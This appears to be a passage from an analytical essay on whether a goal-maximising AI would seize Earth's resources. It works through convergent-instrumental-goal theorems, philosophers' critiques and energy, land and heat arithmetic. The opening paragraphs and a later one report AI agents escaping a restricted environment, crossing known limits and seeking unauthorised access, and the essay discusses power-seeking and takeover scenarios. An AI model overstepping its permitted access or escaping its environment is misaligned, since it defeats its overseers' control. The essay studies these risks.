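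The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a smaller case, in which an internal OpenAI model was explicitly told to post its results only on the workplace chat service Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment so that it could post them publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In the Hugging Face case, according to an OpenAI disclosure cited by the institute, earlier models had met the same obstacle as the attackers and given up. Those models apparently stayed within the limit because they lacked the skill or persistence to get past it.

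It is plausible but unproven that training on measured rewards caused this behaviour. That explanation fits the aims of the Hugging Face attackers and the results of the loophole games, but the models also differed from earlier ones in many other ways. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such incidents can be traced to particular runs of reinforcement learning, which could take weeks or months.

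### From current models to a planetary task

A good test score gives only limited evidence of how a system would behave on a planetary project. Claude Opus 5 made no harmful choice in 132 attempts, 22 at each of six levels. Even if these attempts had been independent, the result would be compatible with a true rate of harmful choices of up to about 2.3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. They were not independent, because the same scenarios came up at every level.

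A project to re-engineer the climate might involve 10,000 decisions that could damage a river, a forest or a food supply. If the system got one in a thousand wrong, it would make about ten harmful choices, and the chance of making none would be about 1 in 22,000.

However, ten scattered mistakes would not exhaust a planet. A maximiser takes every harmful step that raises its score, so its harms share a cause and add up. A system that usually respects people's needs makes occasional errors, and it or the people around it may be able to repair many of them. Those errors would have to be irreversible or share a cause to produce the outcome in the scenario.

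Many agents could fail for the same reason if they were copies of one model and had the same blind spots. Agents can also spread a bad idea among themselves. In the Hugging Face incident, the share of agents on the message board taking part rose rapidly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one found a method that worked. A planetary project would probably also use many agents, and its designers could not count on some of them to restrain the others.

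It's also unclear whether systems will respect unstated limits more or less as they become more capable. Recent, very capable models got the best scores on the ecological test, which supports Pinker's view. The OpenAI cases support the opposite view, because greater persistence let agents cross limits that had held before. A superintelligence might have both better judgement and more persistence, and none of these experiments measures which would prevail when a valuable score depended on doing harm. Its developers might also train it quite differently from a current language model, in which case these results might hardly apply.

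Pinker's objection holds for one version of the scenario. A system that takes instructions in words is unlikely to misunderstand a request for cleaner air so badly that it suffocates everyone. The objection is much weaker for a system that understands the limit but has learned to pursue a measured result. It does not apply if people train an agent directly on a number such as |C − 280| and then give it control.

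Some limits also cannot be learned, however much a system understands, because people have not agreed on them. Heylighen claims that learned values cover most common situations that people discuss in text, but fertilising an ocean is not one of them. A system could read everything ever written and still not know how many fisheries people would give up for half a degree of cooling, or whose rain they would risk. Fishing communities and low-lying cities would probably give different answers.

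## Why more resources help almost any goal

The third premise is that the agent has a use for the things people need. More land, energy or metal would raise its score, and would keep raising it even after taking them began to hurt people. If the agent had no use for these things, it could still be harmless despite ignoring unstated limits. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued for this premise informally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into a small mathematical model and proved three theorems about it.

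They also argued that people may have good reason to expect a capable agent to gather resources even if they have no idea how it would carry out its plan. This was their answer to the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Similarly, someone who plays chess against a much stronger program can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Soares has given the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which might build more and more robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere.

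### The model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into n regions. At each time step, region i is in a state sᵢ that describes everything in it. The agent distributes its resources among the regions and chooses one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, though it can always do nothing. The action and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back.

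"Resources" here includes machines and know-how as well as energy and metal, because owning a rocket factory, for example, makes new actions possible.

The agent scores only the final state of the universe:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ).

The agent carries out a plan with the highest U available to it. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term in U stays the same whatever happens there. For example, a grid planner that counts only its reserve margin might be indifferent to a forest. It would then act in the forest only to get resources for use elsewhere.

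A *cheap lunch* is a course of action within one region that returns everything it uses and at some point yields something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. Their formal definition is stricter, because every step has to return what it used, and a solar panel takes months or years to do so. A looser definition would probably support much the same argument, as long as the agent could spare the energy in the meantime. A cheap lunch is *compatible* with a plan if it needs only resources that the plan leaves idle.

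### Three theorems

Call the region where people live h, and suppose that the agent is indifferent to it.

**Theorem 1.** If a cheap lunch in h is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan takes resources from h.

The proof starts with a best plan that leaves h alone and adds the cheap lunch. The lunch uses idle resources and returns them, so the rest of the plan is unchanged. The term for h is constant, so the total score stays the same and the new plan is also one of the best. This shows only that the agent loses nothing by taking from h.

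**Theorem 2.** Let u be the highest score that the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from h. Suppose that a compatible cheap lunch in h would pay for some plan b in the other regions, and that

U(b) > u.

Then every best plan takes resources from h. The agent scores U(b) plus the constant term for h if it takes the lunch, and at most u plus the same constant, which is less, if it doesn't.

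**Theorem 3.** Now suppose that the agent does place some value on h. Let Δ be the gap, on the agent's own scale, between the best and the worst state of h. Every best plan still takes resources from h if

U(b) > u + Δ.

Even if taking the resources moved h from its best state to its worst, the agent would lose only Δ there and gain more elsewhere. For example, if the state of h can change the agent's score by at most 1,000 points and the resources from h would add 1,500 points elsewhere, the agent takes them.

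The theorems do not determine how many resources the agent takes. A plan that put one solar panel in an empty desert would satisfy all three conclusions.

### The Bit Universe worked by hand

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world, the Bit Universe, to show how far an agent can go in taking resources. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its score is the number of 1s in each region times that region's weight, summed over all regions.

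In this example, there are two regions of four bits each. Region a, the agent's project, starts as 0000 and has a weight of 1. Region h starts as 1010, the pattern that suits the people who live there. The agent starts with no energy.

Suppose h has a weight of zero. If the agent left h alone, it could burn two bits of a to flip the other two and score 2. If it burns all four bits of h instead, it can flip all four bits of a and score 4. No other plan scores as high. The table shows the best plan for this and three other weights.

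| Weight of h | Region a at the end | Region h at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.4 | 1111 | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.8 | 111X | 1X1X | 4.6 |
| 2 | XXX1 | 1111 | 9 |

At a weight of 0.4, the people in h count toward the score, but too little to change the result. At 0.8, the agent keeps the two 1s in h and burns the two 0s, which added nothing to its score. At 2, the agent instead burns most of its own project to fill h with 1s.

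The people in region h don't get 1010 in any of the four cases. If the 1s are farmland and the 0s are wild land, people who wanted both end up with a wasteland, farms among ruins, or only farms. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that the agent will not leave h alone whatever its weights are, because it either uses the region as fuel or rearranges it to suit its own measure.

How much of h the agent needs to burn depends on how much energy it can use. If region a had started as 0011, the agent could have completed it with two flips, using only two bits from h, and burning the other two would have gained it nothing. The general result for an indifferent agent therefore assumes that the other regions contain at least as many 0s as h has bits, so the agent can use all the energy in h.

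### What the result depends on

The agent in the model is a perfect maximiser that finds the best of all possible plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system can do this. They argue that a powerful system that roughly maximises a score would probably also strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. But their model does not show when a limited system would start to do this.

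The agent is scored only on the final state, so buying a forest and stealing it score the same if they lead to the same result. Such a score can't easily include a rule against theft or a penalty for each unit of energy used. It also has no deadline, so the agent loses nothing by gathering resources for a century before it starts work.

In the model, each region changes by a fixed rule, so people can resist only in ways the agent has already taken into account. Spare resources lie idle, whereas a real stockpile needs storage and guards and may attract attention. The regions also affect each other only through the agent's resources, but real regions share air and water, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge in noting that physics has no built-in boundaries.

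Finally, stripping the region has to yield more resources than it uses. If people could defend their land well enough, the agent would have no net gain from taking it. The agent might also get more from people by trading with them, depending on how much power it has over them.

### Some resources or a catastrophic amount

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed criticism of these theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He separates three claims that are easy to confuse. *Goal Realization* is the claim that some things, such as resources, would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents would therefore pursue them. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that those agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

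Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too. Most people want a salary, few would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone seeks to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue resources and power to that last extreme.

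The 2016 theorems fall short of this standard. They show that an agent will sometimes move resources out of a region, which is neither surprising nor alarming, since governments do it all the time. Thorstad also grants that an agent with no concern for people would treat them badly, but sees nothing new in this, and compares it to the way people grind coffee beans every morning without thinking about the beans' welfare.

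This concession matters more for the climate and grid scenarios than Thorstad's tone suggests. Thorstad considers a wide variety of agents, including those that care about people. The scenarios concern an agent whose objective leaves people out and which has not come to care about them on its own. Under those two assumptions, the "coffee bean" case applies, and the remaining question is how many resources the agent can use.

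Thorstad objects that designers choose the weights in the Bit Universe and would naturally give h a large one, so the agent would move resources towards people. The last row of the table supports this, but it also shows that a large weight may not be enough. The weight multiplies a measure of how well h is doing, here the number of 1s, so a larger weight makes the agent pursue that measure harder. This helps people only if the measure includes what they need.

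Thorstad shares Steven Pinker's complaint about machines that are both brilliant and obtuse, and thinks simple fixes might be enough for the agent in the model. The agent could estimate the probability, γ, that people would judge a plan not to be catastrophic, then multiply the plan's score by γ or γ². Or it could ignore any plan for which γ is too low.

These fixes differ in strength. Suppose a sensible plan scores 20 with a γ of 0.99, while a ruinous one scores 100 with a γ of 0.1. Multiplying each score by its γ gives 19.8 for the sensible plan and 10 for the ruinous one, so the sensible plan wins. But if the ruinous plan scores 10,000, it wins with 1,000 to 19.8, and it still wins with 100 to 19.6 if γ is squared. A strict threshold of 0.9 for γ would exclude the ruinous plan whatever it scored, but the threshold still relies on an estimate of γ, which is also subject to Goodhart's law.

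In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asks what kind of misalignment would lead an agent to seek resources even if this disempowered humans. One is *catastrophic underweighting*, in which the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of human disempowerment. Another is *rapid swamping*, in which enough progress on another goal can outweigh that harm. In Theorem 3, the weight on that harm is a fixed amount, Δ, so an agent that gains one point for every unit of energy will eventually gain more than Δ if the energy supply is large enough. Swamping can't happen if the agent's other goals can never be worth more than Δ in total.

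Thorstad thinks developers are unlikely to deploy anything so badly misaligned. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, GPT-4o refused and explained why. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face crossed a limit that they also understood.

### Counting goals

Thorstad's 2026 paper concentrates on a different theorem, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. It covers agents in general and compares how many possible reward functions favour each choice. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room with three states among which it can move freely. If the four states receive different rewards at random, the highest reward is in the room three times out of four, so a patient agent usually goes there. In this sense, most goals favour keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

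To test the argument, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. With 97 states in Dreamland and three in the room, by the same counting, the agent goes to Dreamland 97 per cent of the time. If this correctly predicts behaviour, giving the agent a Dreamland is an easy solution to the danger. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being switched off, the number of states is not a good guide to what it would do.

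The second possibility seems more likely. Thorstad adds that a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the road is not more likely to attack her just because there are many ways to attack her and only one way to help. This criticism doesn't apply to the 2016 theorems, which take the agent's utility as given and don't rely on counting.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow also looks at agents whose goals are unknown. Gallow imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asks whether rationality alone would make some choices more likely than others.

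Gallow points out that something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, if the only goal of Sia, Gallow's hypothetical superintelligent AI, is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, building an industrial empire first would delay the delivery.

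Some people argue that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that doing so would always be worthwhile. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this argument assumes something about the desires of Sia, the hypothetical superintelligence. His answer is only partly convincing, because although Sia's desires determine what counts as a drawback, greater skill reduces the time a project takes and the chance that it fails, whatever Sia wants.

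Gallow finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to keep her present desires and to choose acts that offer more choices later. Two simple cases show how the first and third tendencies arise. In both, every outcome has a random value between 0 and 1. In the first case, Sia chooses among two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others. She picks the coin toss about 29 per cent of the time, rather than 33, because it averages two values and so is less often the best of the three options. In the second, she chooses between one fixed outcome and a later choice between two others, and she takes the later choice two times out of three.

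But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better technology or more resources. Sia, Gallow's hypothetical superintelligent AI, has desires about every feature of the world, so a random set of desires is as likely to favour a world where she has seized the steel industry as one where she hasn't.

Objectives that people write for machines are different. The climate objective |C − 280| depends on one number, so the steel industry matters only as a means of changing that number. A system with this objective is much closer to the agent in Theorem 2, which is indifferent to h and takes resources from it if this helps. Gallow's result is therefore a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence with unknown goals would seek resources by default, but we can infer little from it about a system with a narrow, known objective.

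### When power is convergent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025), another philosopher, tries to preserve what is right in the original idea. Tarsney describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* the agent can bring about, each a list of outcomes with their probabilities. A position gives more power if this set is larger. "Larger" can mean several things, and the prediction depends on which meaning applies.

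| What the more powerful position offers | Would an agent with random goals choose it? |
|---|---|
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, and some others | More likely than not |
| Every lottery that the weaker one offers, with room to improve on it in any direction | Almost certainly |
| The same as the first row, but only after swapping some outcomes for others | At least as likely as not |
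| The same as the second row, but only after swapping some outcomes for others | More likely than not |

Money, energy and computing power roughly fit the second row, because they can raise the chance of success at nearly anything. Continuing to exist often fits too, since an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery left. An agent that stands to gain this much will also accept some loss or risk for that gain.

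Most real choices don't fit any row, because each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict what agents with random goals would choose. Suppose an agent in one position can rule out any one of four outcomes, leaving the other three equally likely. In another position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half, leaving the rest at one sixth each.

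An agent that is happy with every outcome except one does better in the first position, where it can be certain of avoiding the bad outcome, than in the second, where it would face a one-in-six risk of it. An agent that is happy with only one outcome does better in the second position, where it gets that outcome half the time instead of a third of the time. No ranking of the two positions by power would therefore predict both agents' choices.

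The prediction becomes stronger if an agent has a real chance of gaining nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help it achieve almost any goal. But Tarsney notes that the agent may still not seek this power if its prospects are already very good or if trying would require giving up a great deal.

This exception matters for grids. If the agent's utility runs from 0, for a failed bid for power, to 1, for complete success, the bid is worthwhile only if its chance of success is greater than the utility the agent can expect without it. A controller that scores the share of demand it meets, and already meets 99.99 per cent, would need a better than 99.99 per cent chance of success. A planner that maximises its reserve margin might have a margin of 10 per cent now and be able to reach a million per cent with the whole planet's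 resources. It would need only a better than one in 100,000 chance.

Tarsney also warns that one agent's power need not reduce another's. In a group so deferential that everyone accepts whatever pizza topping anyone else suggests, every member has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when people want different things and won't give way. For example, the same hectare can't hold both a wheat field and a solar farm that covers all of it.

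Tarsney defends only one step of the argument, and does not claim that future AI systems will have random goals or be hard to align. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be alarming. That is a fair point about how much evidence people should demand before they worry, but it is not evidence that the chance is 50 per cent.

### Resources elsewhere

The Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so an AI that wanted more resources might get them elsewhere. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone.

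They reply that a maximiser can use both the asteroid belt and the Earth, even if sunlight is easier to collect in the belt. It would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, which they doubt, given how readily humans have drawn a surplus from the biosphere.

The reply is sound within the model, but abundant resources in space could still delay the agent's use of the Earth. A cheap lunch requires idle resources, and the agent would have none if all its machines were gathering more among the asteroids than they could on Earth. It would turn to the Earth later, once the better sites were full.

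Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated in a 2024 essay that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would give up about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. This loss is very small but not zero, and an agent with no concern for people has no reason to accept it. Yudkowsky compared it to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but wouldn't necessarily hand over.

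The counter-argument is that the AI would need to care about people only slightly to spare the Earth. Suppose it gives a weight of ε to the survival of life on Earth and 1 − ε to the share of the Sun's output it collects. Leaving a gap in its collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth adds ε to its score and subtracts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so it spares the Earth if ε is more than about half a billionth. A system that has learned from human writing could easily have that much concern for people, even if its training went badly wrong in other ways.

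This is a strong argument against an AI with a slight but genuine concern for people. It is weaker if the AI cares about something that only resembles their welfare. In the Bit Universe, the agent with a weight of 2 cared more about h than about its own project but still destroyed the pattern that people wanted. An AI that slightly prefers that humans exist might keep a few thousand of them in an enclosure.

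The calculation also assumes that the AI already has the rest of the Sun's output. An agent that starts on Earth can at first reach almost no resources elsewhere, so sparing Earth's would mean giving up nearly everything within its reach. A patient agent can take what it needs to leave Earth and get the rest in space, but if its objective rewards speed, a concern of half a billionth won't stop it from using Earth's resources.

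Resources in space would do little to help with many climate and grid goals, because the carbon dioxide to be removed is in the Earth's air and a grid's customers live on the ground. An AI might use asteroid metal to build equipment, but it could still fertilise the ocean or plant forests on farmland if those were the easiest ways to raise its score.

### Minsky's prover and what happened in 2026

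In later versions of Marvin Minsky's Riemann hypothesis example, including the one in Bostrom's 2014 book, the AI converts the whole solar system, not just the Earth, into *computronium*, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. LessWrong's wiki entry on the scenario, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, credits the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking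 programs.

Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026) attributes the result to patient prompting of an unreleased model. Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing power the result took. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) argues that computing power was central, and that individuals with an ordinary subscription could not have done the same.

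If so, Minsky was right that computing power helps with this goal. But no AI seized any, which illustrates the distinction Gallow and Thorstad draw between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. In an earlier attempt described by Anthropic, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a partial result. It offered to write up that result as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. A maximiser in Minsky's sense would have treated the failure as a reason to get more computers.

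The task was also finite. Once a proof passes the checks, more computing power does almost nothing to help prove the hypothesis. A strict maximiser could still keep building new programs to check the proof, like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips.

A budget limits how much even a maximiser can use, as long as the agent can't get round it. Suppose that every $10 million of computing halves the chance of failing to find a proof. A prover with $60 million has to accept a 1.6 per cent chance of failure. If computing were free and unlimited, the prover would still gain from a thirtieth block of the same size, which would cut the chance of failure from about one in 500 million to one in a billion.

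The proof is much weaker evidence about agents without such a budget. A company decided how much computing the model could use and a mathematician directed the work, so the fifth premise, about control, did not hold. There is also no sign that the model was a maximiser. The outcome shows that people can get an extraordinary result from a capable AI without the disaster in the story, but it does not show what would have happened if the AI had controlled its own supply of computers.

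The task was also possible, which the prover could not have determined in advance. If no proof had existed, a search with no budget limit would never have finished on its own. In OpenAI's July 2026 security test, where some tasks were impossible, hundreds of agents did try to get access that nobody had given them.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as calling the hypothesis the result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI itself, and compares the proof to a private company producing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams allows for that reading but also for a milder one, in which skill at mathematics does not carry over to messier tasks such as planning a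 wedding.

Either way, the warning is about what AI systems can do and doesn't address the third premise, which is about what their goals would lead them to take. Limiting the resources used for a climate or grid goal is harder than limiting those used for a proof, because the work is ongoing. A system that lowers carbon dioxide to 280 parts per million then has to keep it there, and a grid has to meet demand every day. People would have to renew the resource budget for as long as the system ran, and they could set it too high each time.

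## How much resource use would change the biosphere

A resource budget protects people only if whoever sets it knows roughly how much use is harmful. The argument's fourth premise is that harmful amounts are physically reachable, and fairly simple arithmetic is enough to test it. The harms here would take only very large numbers of ordinary things such as power stations and solar panels, whereas Russell's oxygen-consuming catalyst depended on chemistry that doesn't exist.

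The world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (6 × 10²⁰ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is an average of 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. Supply grew by 1.7 per cent that year and has grown six-fold over the past 75 years, or about 2.4 per cent a year.

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). The agency then expected them to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, and raised this to 1,000 in November. That would be an average of 114 gigawatts, about 0.6 per cent of today's world energy use. Running computers at that scale would not come close to exhausting the planet's resources, so the larger amounts below are for an AI that keeps building industry.

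### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it first drives a motor, lights a room or runs a computer chip. The Earth can lose that heat only by radiating it to space, and it radiates more only when it is warmer. The energy in coal, uranium or fusion fuel would otherwise stay in the fuel, so using it adds heat to the planet. Sunlight, however, warms the planet whether or not people use it. A field turns the sunlight it absorbs into heat at once, while a solar panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat when it is used.

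Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. That is slightly too generous to solar power, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover and reflect less sunlight back to space. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, derive the extra heat, Q, from panels that produce power P:

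Q = P (A − Aₚ) / (1 − Aₚ),

where A is the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3, and Aₚ is the share that the panels reflect. Perfectly black panels would add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt of power.

Their formula assumes panels convert all the sunlight they absorb, but real panels convert only about a fifth of the light that falls on them. Suppose sunlight averages 200 watts per square metre and the panels reflect 10 per cent of it. On farmland that reflects 20 per cent, each square metre of panel absorbs an extra 20 watts and produces 40 watts of electricity, so the planet gains half a watt of heat per watt of electricity. On pale desert sand that reflects 40 per cent, it gains 1.5 watts. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds 3 watts of heat per watt of electricity.

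The Earth's surface covers 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. One petawatt is 1,000 terawatts, or 10¹⁵ watts, so a petawatt of new heat spread over the whole surface is

10¹⁵ / (5.1 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2 watts per square metre.

Today's energy use of 19 terawatts releases about 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Balbi and Lingam compare this with the 2.7 watts per square metre trapped by the greenhouse gases that people have added to the air. Waste heat is therefore negligible for now, except in large cities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated in its 2021 assessment that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap about 3.9 watts per square metre. Waste heat would match that if energy use reached 2 petawatts, a little over 100 times today's level.

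A simple model gives the temperature at higher levels. The Earth absorbs about 238 watts of sunlight per square metre and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15°C). If q is the waste heat per square metre, the new temperature is

T = 288 × (1 + q/238)^(1/4).

Balbi and Lingam identify several temperatures that would endanger life. The table lists the power needed to reach each temperature and how long power use would take to grow to that level from 19 terawatts.

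| Warming in the model | What might happen | Power | Multiple of today's use | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | As much extra heat as from doubled carbon dioxide | 2 PW | 100 | 200 | 7 |
| 6°C | Global collapse of biodiversity | 10 PW | 550 | 280 | 9 |
| 12°C | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals | 22 PW | 1,100 | 310 | 10 |
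| 42°C | The planet starts losing its water to space | 88 PW | 4,600 | 370 | 12 |
| 85°C | The average surface temperature reaches 100°C | 220 PW | 12,000 | 410 | 14 |

The warming would probably be worse than this, because the model keeps the atmosphere fixed. In reality, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The IPCC's best estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide is 3°C, two and a half times what the model gives. The dangerous temperatures might therefore be reached at less than half the power shown. The upper layers of the ocean would delay the warming, but by years rather than centuries.

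A factor of two matters much less for the dates, bringing them forward by about 30 years at 2.3 per cent growth and by one year if energy use doubles annually. In the 1960s, the Soviet climate scientist Budyko calculated that heat from human energy use would rival the Sun's in less than 200 years at the growth rate of the time. At the 2025 growth rate, it would take more than 500 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, get similar results from an even simpler model. Their model planet has no greenhouse effect, so it needs about 430 petawatts of extra heat to reach 100°C. This takes 333 years at 3 per cent growth and 67 years at 15 per cent, which is roughly how fast data centres' electricity demand has grown in recent years.

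The 67-year figure is too alarming as a forecast because it applies the growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy use from the start. If the 15 per cent annual growth applied only to the 55 gigawatts that data centres use now, reaching the same limit would take about 106 years. Growth for that long is also a big assumption, although an AI that was free to build and had no reason to stop might come closer to sustaining it than a market would.

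Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would cause trouble much sooner. Energy use emitted about 36 billion tonnes of it in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. Ten times today's energy use, with the same mix of fuels, would emit about 360 billion tonnes a year. If half of that stayed in the air, the concentration would rise by about 23 parts per million a year and reach twice the preindustrial level in about six years. Unlike an AI with a carbon goal, a grid planner that counted only its reserve margin would not avoid these emissions.

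### Land

Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power but takes far more land. With sunlight averaging 200 watts per square metre, panels that convert a fifth of it, and panels covering half of the site, a solar farm produces 20 watts per square metre. A petawatt then needs

10¹⁵ / 20 = 5 × 10¹³ square metres,

or 50 million square kilometres. The world has about 48 million square kilometres of farmland, two-thirds of it pasture. Covering all of it would end nearly all farming while the panels added only about 1 watt of heat per square metre, so people would run out of food long before the planet overheated.

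Supplying the 19 terawatts the world uses today from solar farms would take about 1 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Egypt. If solar capacity doubled every year from there, all of it on farmland, it would cover all the farmland in less than six years. Half the farmland would still be free a year before that, so people who waited for a serious food shortage before objecting would have little time left.

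An AI might have no reason to start with farmland. Deserts are sunnier, and the Sahara alone covers about 9 million square kilometres. At 25 watts per square metre, solar farms there could supply 230 terawatts, 12 times today's energy use. Better panels packed edge to edge might produce 100 watts per square metre, and a petawatt would then need only about 10 million square kilometres. Panels can also float on the sea, though they would shade the plankton beneath them. Generating a petawatt therefore need not use up farmland, but a planner that gave no weight to food would spare it only if other sites were cheaper or easier to reach.

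Building on deserts or using better panels would not make room for exponential growth in solar power for long. The Sahara would provide space for less than four more years of growth if capacity doubled annually. In a simulation by Nachtrieb and Smith, where AI's energy demand grows by 15 per cent a year and other demand by 2 per cent, solar panels cover the world's land by about 2100.

Nuclear plants generate several hundred watts per square metre of site, so they would leave most farmland untouched. An AI that relied on them would be limited by heat rather than land.

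### Could an AI's power plants boil the oceans?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in their 2025 book that an AI's power plants could boil the oceans. The oceans contain about 1.4 × 10²¹ kilograms of water at an average temperature of about 4°C. Warming a kilogram of seawater by one degree takes about 4,000 joules, and turning it to steam takes a further 2.26 million. The total is

1.4 × 10²¹ × (4,000 × 96 + 2,260,000) ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules,

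about 6 million years of today's energy use. The first 15 per cent brings the water to 100°C, and the rest boils it away. This is only a rough figure, because a thick atmosphere of steam would raise the boiling point.

Boiling the oceans would require fusion, because ordinary fuels could not supply enough energy. Nachtrieb and Smith list the world's resources of coal, oil, gas and uranium, which together hold about 6.4 × 10²³ joules. Using all of them would directly warm the oceans by about 0.1°C, though the carbon dioxide released would cause much more warming.

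Each cubic metre of seawater holds 33 grams of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that can be used as fusion fuel. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that fusing all the deuterium in the sea would release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules, more than 4,000 times the energy needed to boil the sea away. Researchers have achieved scientific breakeven in a fusion experiment, but companies are still developing the first commercial plants.

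| Power released as heat | Time to reach 100°C | Time to boil the oceans away |
|---|---|---|
| 19 TW (today) | 900,000 years | 6 million years |
| 1 PW | 17,000 years | 120,000 years |
| 100 PW | 170 years | 1,200 years |
| 1,000 PW | 17 years | 120 years |
| 10,000 PW | 1.7 years | 12 years |

These times assume that no heat escapes to space. In reality, at 19 terawatts or 1 petawatt the oceans would never boil, because the Earth would warm by a degree or two at most and then radiate the extra heat as fast as it arrived. At 100 petawatts the surface would settle at about 60°C in the simple model, close to the point where water vapour makes that model unreliable. Only the power levels in the last two rows would boil the oceans through direct heating alone, and 1,000 petawatts is nearly six times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

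Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that the energy exists, but ocean boiling is a misleading measure of the danger because everyone would be dead before it happened. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, large parts of the planet would become uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals after about ten years, and the oceans would boil away after about 22. Killing most people would take thousands of times less power than boiling away the oceans that quickly.

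An AI might also have its own reasons to stop before then, because computers need cooling and heat engines produce less work in hotter surroundings. A heat engine's efficiency cannot exceed 1 − T_C/T_H, where T_C and T_H are the temperatures of its cold and hot sides in kelvin. For a plant with a hot side at 600 kelvin, this limit falls from 50 per cent in surroundings at 27°C to 38 per cent at 100°C. A planner could accept that loss if building more plants still raised its total output, and the loss would give it no reason to stop at a temperature that suits people.

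### Fresh water and metals

Fresh water is more likely to run out than to limit an AI's growth. A power plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity produces 2 kilowatt-hours of waste heat for every kilowatt-hour of electricity. Removing that heat by evaporation takes about 3 litres of water. Generating a petawatt of electricity this way would evaporate about 26,000 cubic kilometres of water a year, nearly two-thirds of the flow of all the world's rivers. An AI could switch to seawater or air cooling, so a shortage of fresh water would not hold it back for long, but farms and towns downstream could not replace the lost water so easily.

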